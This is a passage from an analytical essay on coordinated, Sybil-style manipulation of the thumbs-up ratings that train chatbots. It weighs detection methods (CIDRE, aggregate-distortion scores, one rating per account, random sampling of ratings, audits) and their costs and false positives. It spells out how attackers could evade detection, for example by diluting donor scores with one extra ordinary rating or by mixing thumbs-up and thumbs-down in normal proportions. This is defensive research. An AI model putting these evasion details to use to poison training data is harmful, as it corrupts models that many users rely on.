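Liu and colleagues also tested remedies on 48 people's ratings of how hazardous road scenes in videos looked. One collector tried to push the model's scores up and another tried to push them down, and the resulting scores differed by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale. When a rule that ignored past judgments fixed half of the assignments in advance, the difference fell to 2.8 points without reducing anyone's workload. Making each person rate a set number of videos of each type also reduced the difference, but a similar rule showed no clear benefit for chatbot conversations.

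Correcting the scores afterwards, by shifting each model's average to match a separate set of judgments, only halved the upward collector's effect on the share of high-hazard videos, from 12 points to 6. The researchers recommend that auditors record how an organisation assigned its raters and what it knew about them at the time, as well as how many ratings each person gave.

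## Do the citation and download tests work on user ratings?

Kojaku and colleagues suggested in 2021 that CIDRE could also find manipulated ratings on shopping sites and social media. Nobody appears to have published a trial of it, or of any other citation or download test, on the ratings that train AI models. The closest is a 2026 experiment on Amazon reviews. The case for using these tests on a chatbot's thumbs-up ratings therefore rests mostly on argument. Whether they would work depends a lot on who is rigging the ratings.

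### A different adversary

| | Journals that trade citations | Authors who inflate downloads | Accounts that steer a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A named journal with named editors | An IP address, a cookie or an account | An account that may carry no real name |
| Cost of a new identity | Years of publishing | Almost nothing, unless the site requires an account | An email address or a phone number, perhaps $3 a month |
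| Actions needed | Often hundreds of citations | Enough to overtake the next paper in a top-ten list | Perhaps a few hundred ratings |
| Goal | A higher count | A higher count | A changed answer |
| Is success visible? | Yes, when impact factors come out each June | Yes, at once on SSRN | Only by questioning the model after its next update |
| Penalty | No impact factor for a year | The download doesn't count | A closed account |
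| Known cases | 46 pairs of journals that Clarivate had suspended by 2019 | Many suspicious downloads in SSRN's records | None confirmed in public |

Citation sellers who invent authors don't fit the first column. They have more in common with the accounts in the last one.

The $3 figure is for Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers rate short corrections to posts. Raters must verify a phone number, so *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used the price of a cheap prepaid plan as the cost of an account. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but are also judging their own employer's product. A chatbot that asks only for an email address would be cheaper to attack.

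The attacker's goal matters most when choosing a test. Citation and download tests check for counts that are too high, but the attacker that Hillel and colleagues simulated rated answers both up and down. Against GPT-5, it would have given a thumbs-up 43% of the time and a thumbs-down 57%, as a slightly critical honest user might. The topic would get more ratings than usual, but its share of thumbs-up might not change.

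Penalties are also weaker for manipulating ratings than for manipulating citations. AI companies do close groups of linked accounts. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ban on a network that posed as a dating agency to deceive young men in Indonesia, though that case did not involve ratings. But losing a $3 account is a small setback compared with losing an impact factor, after which a journal may lose authors for years.

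The lack of known cases is hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody has tried, or perhaps somebody has and only the company could have noticed.

### How CIDRE misses 300 accounts that rate alike

In a citation test adapted to ratings, accounts would replace donor journals and topics would replace recipient journals. Kojaku's team has already proposed a version for a network with two kinds of points, authors and the journals they publish in. But a chatbot writes each answer afresh, so ratings don't accumulate on one item the way citations do on a paper. The company would first have to sort rated conversations into topics, and a careless split could hide a campaign by spreading it across several of them.

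Suppose users give 1,000,000 ratings across 800,000 different account–topic pairs. One topic gets 2,000 ratings, 900 of them from 300 accounts that act together. Each of these accounts gives 20 ratings in total, including three on the target topic.

If everyone rated topics in proportion to their overall popularity, the expected number of ratings from one of these accounts on that topic would be

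20 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.04.

The chance of three or more is then about 0.00001, but CIDRE corrects for the number of pairs it tests. If the 300 accounts have the only small p-values, the cutoff is 0.01 × 300 / 800,000, or about 0.000004, and all 300 p-values are above it.

A larger group would be no easier to detect. Each extra account loosens the cutoff a little, but its ratings also add to the topic's total, which raises the expected number that CIDRE calculates for everyone. With the other ratings held fixed, three ratings per account would not be enough for detection at any group size.

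CIDRE's actual rules make accounts even harder to flag, because they raise every expected count below 1 to 1. That makes the p-value 0.08, and an account in a group of 300 would need nine ratings on the topic to stand out.

The same arithmetic shows a large excess for the group as a whole. The 300 accounts gave 6,000 ratings. CIDRE's formula predicts that 12 of these would be on the target topic, but 900 were. The excess is obvious without a careful significance test, but only once someone has identified the 300 accounts.

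The donor score is also easy to escape. Three ratings out of 20 gives each account a score of 0.15, exactly at CIDRE's threshold. If each account rates one more ordinary answer, its score falls to 0.143 and CIDRE removes the account from the suspected group. The topic then has no donors left, so CIDRE drops it too, even though 45% of its ratings came from the group. Diluting the score this way is easier for an account than for a journal, which would have to publish more papers.

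A null model that allowed for people's interests would be fairer to honest users, but it could also make the group's ratings look normal. If it put the 300 accounts in one block and the topic in another, the expected count would be exactly three ratings from each account, and the test would flag nothing. Three hundred nurses who often rate medical answers could produce the same pattern.

CIDRE is therefore useful for measuring a group that an investigator already suspects, but it is poor at finding new groups. Lockstep detectors such as CopyCatch and FRAUDAR search for groups, but they need accounts that return to several of the same items, and here the accounts share only one topic.

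Evidence from outside the ratings may work better. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ratings of AI agents on three public blockchains, where anyone can trace which wallets share a funding source. Based on shared funding, it identified about 91% of reviewers on Base, 74% on Ethereum and 59% on BSC as likely Sybil accounts. Shared funding strongly suggests a Sybil account but doesn't prove it, and these ratings affect an agent's reputation, not its training. A chatbot company has similar evidence in payment cards, phone numbers and IP addresses, although free accounts have no card.

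### Looking for the distortion first

In the Amazon experiment, by contrast, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first look for ratings that have shifted as a whole, then check which accounts appear repeatedly where those shifts occurred.

Their method measures how far, on average, the star ratings in a batch of reviews would have to move to match the product's earlier mix of ratings. Even honest batches differ a little by chance, so it subtracts the distance expected from chance alone. The result, d, is positive when the batch differs more than chance would predict and can be negative otherwise. An account's score is the sum of d over the batches it took part in. An honest reviewer's positive and negative values should roughly cancel, even over many batches, while a manipulator's score keeps rising.

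To test this, the team took real reviews of home and kitchen products, changed six ratings in a batch of 30 to five stars, and assigned the changed ratings to invented accounts. When each invented account appeared once, the score was no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.50). The AUC rose to 0.71 when each account appeared eight times and to 0.80 when each appeared 16 times.

Counting how often each account appeared was much simpler than the score and worked better. It gave an AUC of almost 1 at two or more appearances, because real reviewers rarely appeared twice. To find half the planted accounts among about 1.68 million real ones, an investigator would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts using the score but only 907 using the count.

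The score helps when accounts are equally active. The team paired each invented account with a twin that had an identical history, except that nobody had manipulated the ratings around it. Counting activity could not separate the twins, by design, but the score did so with an AUC of 0.74. This comparison may be closer to a chatbot, where many honest people return every day.

The best results on star ratings would not carry over to thumbs ratings. When the planted reviews changed the spread of star ratings without changing their average, the AUC reached 0.91 with one measure of distance and 0.97 with another. Thumbs ratings have only two values, so their spread can't change unless their average does. An attacker who mixed thumbs-up and thumbs-down in the usual proportions would leave no distortion to find.

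Guo and colleagues also exclude attackers whose accounts are effectively free to replace. These may be the most likely attackers for a chatbot with free registration.

AI companies could still search for distorted batches after separating ratings from users, because the search doesn't use account identities. Only the account scores require knowing which user gave each rating.

### Is there a normal pattern to compare with?

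All these methods need some idea of what honest ratings look like, but in the Amazon data, ordinary change over time moved the ratings more than the attack did. In batches without planted ratings, the average distortion was 0.10 above what chance predicted, even after correcting for the limited number of earlier reviews. The planted ratings added only 0.076.

Chatbot feedback is messier. Liu and colleagues studied chat logs and found that typed praise was rare and that its meaning depended on the site. The prompts that led to praise were worse than average on Chatbot Arena, where people often praised models for breaking safety rules, but such prompts were the best in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free GPT service. A null model built on data from one product could therefore be badly wrong for another.

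Honest users also downvote good answers. *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of a tax assistant that gets a thumbs-down for correctly telling a user they owe $4,200. This is only an illustration, but anyone who has worked in customer service will find it plausible.

A single person's ratings can also be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar exchanges. In one dataset, about 20% of the pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Accounts with inconsistent ratings are therefore not necessarily fake, and a seller's accounts might look unusually consistent.

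Averaging over many users removes most random errors of this kind, but not the effects of shared influences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that paid raters who work under the same stressful conditions may all shift their judgments in the same direction. They have no data on this yet, but chatbot users clearly share some influences too, such as an outage or a bad update that annoys many of them at once.

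Even a small shared influence on honest raters can cause false alarms in a test that assumes they decide independently. Suppose 400 honest people rate answers on a topic, and each has a 50% chance of clicking thumbs-up. If they decide independently, the share of thumbs-up will be more than 7.5 percentage points away from 50% only about once in 370 times. With a correlation of just 0.01 between any two raters, the variance is about five times as large, and an investigator who treated a gap of that size as a sign of coordination would wrongly suspect these raters about 18% of the time.

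Honest ratings can still give a usable null model of how many answers people rate, how quickly, and on how many subjects. They are a much weaker guide to which answers people ought to like, so testing whether accounts act together is more reliable than judging whether their opinions are normal.

### One count per person, and the price of an account

Download rules transfer to user ratings better than CIDRE does because they don't require identifying who is guilty. The most useful rule is probably to limit how much one identity can add, as COUNTER does with unique requests. A company could count only one rating per account on each topic. In the example above, this would cut the group's contribution from 900 ratings to 300. If the honest raters had each rated the topic once, the group's share would fall from 45% to 21%.

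That rule forces an attacker to get more accounts. Selvam's team estimated that an attack on Community Notes would cost $3 for each account and $0.05 for the time to cast each vote. The table applies those prices to 200 ratings, the number in Hillel's main experiments.

| Rule | Accounts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit per account | 1 | $13 |
| One rating per account on each topic | 200 | $610 |
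| Only ratings requested from a random 1% of accounts | 20,000 | $60,010 |

An attack on a commercial chatbot might need far more than 200 ratings, and accounts might cost less than $3. The comparison between the rows is more reliable than the totals.

The last rule is hard to beat because the attacker can't choose which accounts the company asks. X uses a milder version that still lets users rate whatever they like. Its software recalculates a note's score using only the ratings it asked contributors for, and holds the note back if the new score differs too much from the original. A chatbot company could do the same by comparing the ratings people volunteer with the ones it requests at random.

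If a company could adopt only one defence, I would choose this one, except that it fails on rare subjects. Asking for 1% of the 2,000 ratings in the example would yield only 20, and the share of thumbs-up among 20 honest raters can easily be off by 20 percentage points by chance. Rare subjects are also where a few planted ratings probably do the most damage.

Another option is to give new accounts no weight. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) simulated attacks on a reconstruction of the existing Community Notes algorithm and found that 20 new accounts could get 69.5% of the targeted notes published, compared with 66.5% for 20 established accounts. The study proposes an additional publishing rule that new accounts cannot influence, although they could still attack through the existing algorithm.

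Ignoring ratings from newcomers could exclude most of a chatbot's users. Chatbot Arena's users cast an average of 3.5 votes each, which is too few to build much of a record. A seller can also get around the filter by letting accounts age before using them.

### Discounting without a warning

Unlike SSRN, a chatbot company doesn't have to warn anyone. It can thank every user for their feedback and decide later which ratings to use. An attacker would then have to wait for the next version of the model and question it, without knowing which ratings got through. The company has less of this advantage if it releases a new version every few hours, as Cursor has done.

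Some training methods already weight some ratings more than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* describes one that estimates how reliable each rater is and prioritizes ratings on which people agree. This should reduce the influence of careless raters, but it could increase the influence of a coordinated group. 300 accounts with the same instructions agree perfectly, and their view may be the consensus on a topic that few other people rate.

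Genuine users may also exaggerate in their ratings to get the model they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a training method meant to resist this without paying people to be honest. Resisting exaggeration doesn't by itself stop one person from posing as 200 people.

### Checking ratings against something else

Just as PLOS checks downloads against page views, a chatbot company could compare thumbs ratings with whether people copied the answer, asked again or came back the next day. These signals are easy to fake if the same account produces them all, so the comparison would mainly catch attackers who fake only the ratings.

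Using another AI model to check the ratings has a serious weakness, because the model may not recognize when an answer has been corrected. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without feedback that pointed to the problem. Feedback raised the share of errors the stronger model fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%. In the cases it fixed only with feedback, an AI judge comparing the two revisions preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time.

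The judge did worse in real conversations, at 34%, though that figure is less reliable because human reviewers often disagreed with the software about whether a problem was fixed. Either way, a company that discarded ratings whenever an AI judge disagreed with them would lose some of the feedback it most needed, from users who had noticed something the judge missed.

Checking specific facts is more promising. Some citation tests work because they can compare the citing sentence with the text of the cited paper. Similarly, a company could check a highly rated claim about yesterday's stock market against the news, or run a security scanner on highly rated code. These checks wouldn't depend on how many accounts were involved or how human they looked, but they wouldn't help with ratings of tone, taste or kindness.

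A sincere rating from a real person can still be bad training data, because it may not apply to other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify real negative feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as containing something useful for all users who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal, as when a user who asked for pasta turned out to want vegan pasta.

### Planted ratings, AI agents and corrections

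COUNTER's audits are easy to adapt to user ratings. An auditor could open 300 accounts, have them promote a harmless invented claim, and see how many of their ratings reached the training data. If the filter caught 285 of the accounts, its detection rate for that kind of campaign would be 95%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. The company could remove the other 15 accounts' ratings before training, or train a small test model with and without those ratings to see whether they changed its answers.

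Measuring false positives takes more work, because the auditor needs accounts that are known to be honest. Paid testers who use the chatbot normally could provide them. If the filter flagged ten of 1,000 honest accounts, the true false positive rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%. An audit can only test the tactics its designers think of, but it would still be a big improvement on the published evidence, which contains no such figures for any chatbot.

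COUNTER's separate category for AI agents also makes sense for user ratings. An agent that rates another model's answer may report something useful, such as whether the code ran, but its rating isn't evidence of what people like. Companies can separate out the ratings of agents they recognise, but not those of agents that pass as people.

Ratings differ most from downloads in how hard they are to correct. A publisher that discovers 500 false downloads can subtract them and issue a new report. If a company finds false ratings after training a model on them, it has to return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or train again without those ratings.

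Frequent updates make this harder. If a company releases a new version every five hours, a campaign that goes unnoticed for 30 days could influence 144 versions. Reverting to the last version before the campaign would also discard a month of legitimate improvements. The company can limit the damage by recording which ratings went into each version and by holding new ratings for a while before using them.

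### When nine flags in ten are wrong

Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a coordinated group, and a test catches 95% of those accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That would be much better than most results so far. Among a million accounts, the test would flag 950 coordinated accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts would be coordinated.

That may be fine for training data. If the company ignored ratings from all the flagged accounts, it would lose 1% of its honest raters, and the share of coordinated accounts would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. Those honest raters could still use the chatbot.

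Clarivate's 2026 release covered 22,643 journals. At the same rates, the test would flag about 22 coordinated journals and 226 honest ones. Suspending the honest ones would harm the people who edit and publish in them. Suspending a journal therefore needs better evidence than this, and so does closing a person's account, with all their saved work.

Requiring a second, equally good test to agree would make about 90% of flags correct, provided the two tests' errors were independent. If both tests count a short history as a sign of manipulation, they would flag many of the same newcomers, and the second would add little.

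A weakness in the argument for discounting is that false positives may not be random. Suppose 1% of users belong to a close-knit community that shares links and often rates the same answers. A test that flagged all of them and no other honest users would have a false positive rate of only about 1%, and the company could not tell from that rate that the community had lost all its influence on the model.

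Filters designed for other purposes can also screen out particular opinions. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Those raters also tended to see less harm, so the filter disproportionately removed people with that view. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, explicitly aims to "identify and suppress problematic minority samples". It uses the model's own predictions to find them, but sincere, unusual tastes can also be hard to predict.

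Some coordinated campaigns also deserve to succeed. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) study users who coordinate changes to shared data to steer a model, and they treat this as a complement to regulation. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) mentions a real example of collective pressure on an algorithm, #DeclineNow, in which DoorDash drivers rejected low-paying orders together so that the company's software would raise its offers. A lockstep detector might well have correctly flagged those drivers as acting together.

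I think it is best to be strict about fake identities and more careful with coordination. Fifty patients who agree to give a thumbs-down to dangerous advice about their illness are still 50 people, unlike one person with 50 accounts. The two sets of ratings could look identical, so only evidence about the accounts themselves can separate them.

Even the patients' ratings perhaps shouldn't go straight into training, since they weren't independent. But ignoring them would be foolish if the advice really is dangerous. Someone should read the answers when one subject gets a sudden run of thumbs-down.

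Mistakes are harder to correct when an AI company silently discounts users' ratings than when a journal is suspended, because the users never find out and so can't appeal. AI companies could publish how many accounts they discount in each country and language. This would reveal little to attackers and might show when a whole group's ratings had stopped counting.
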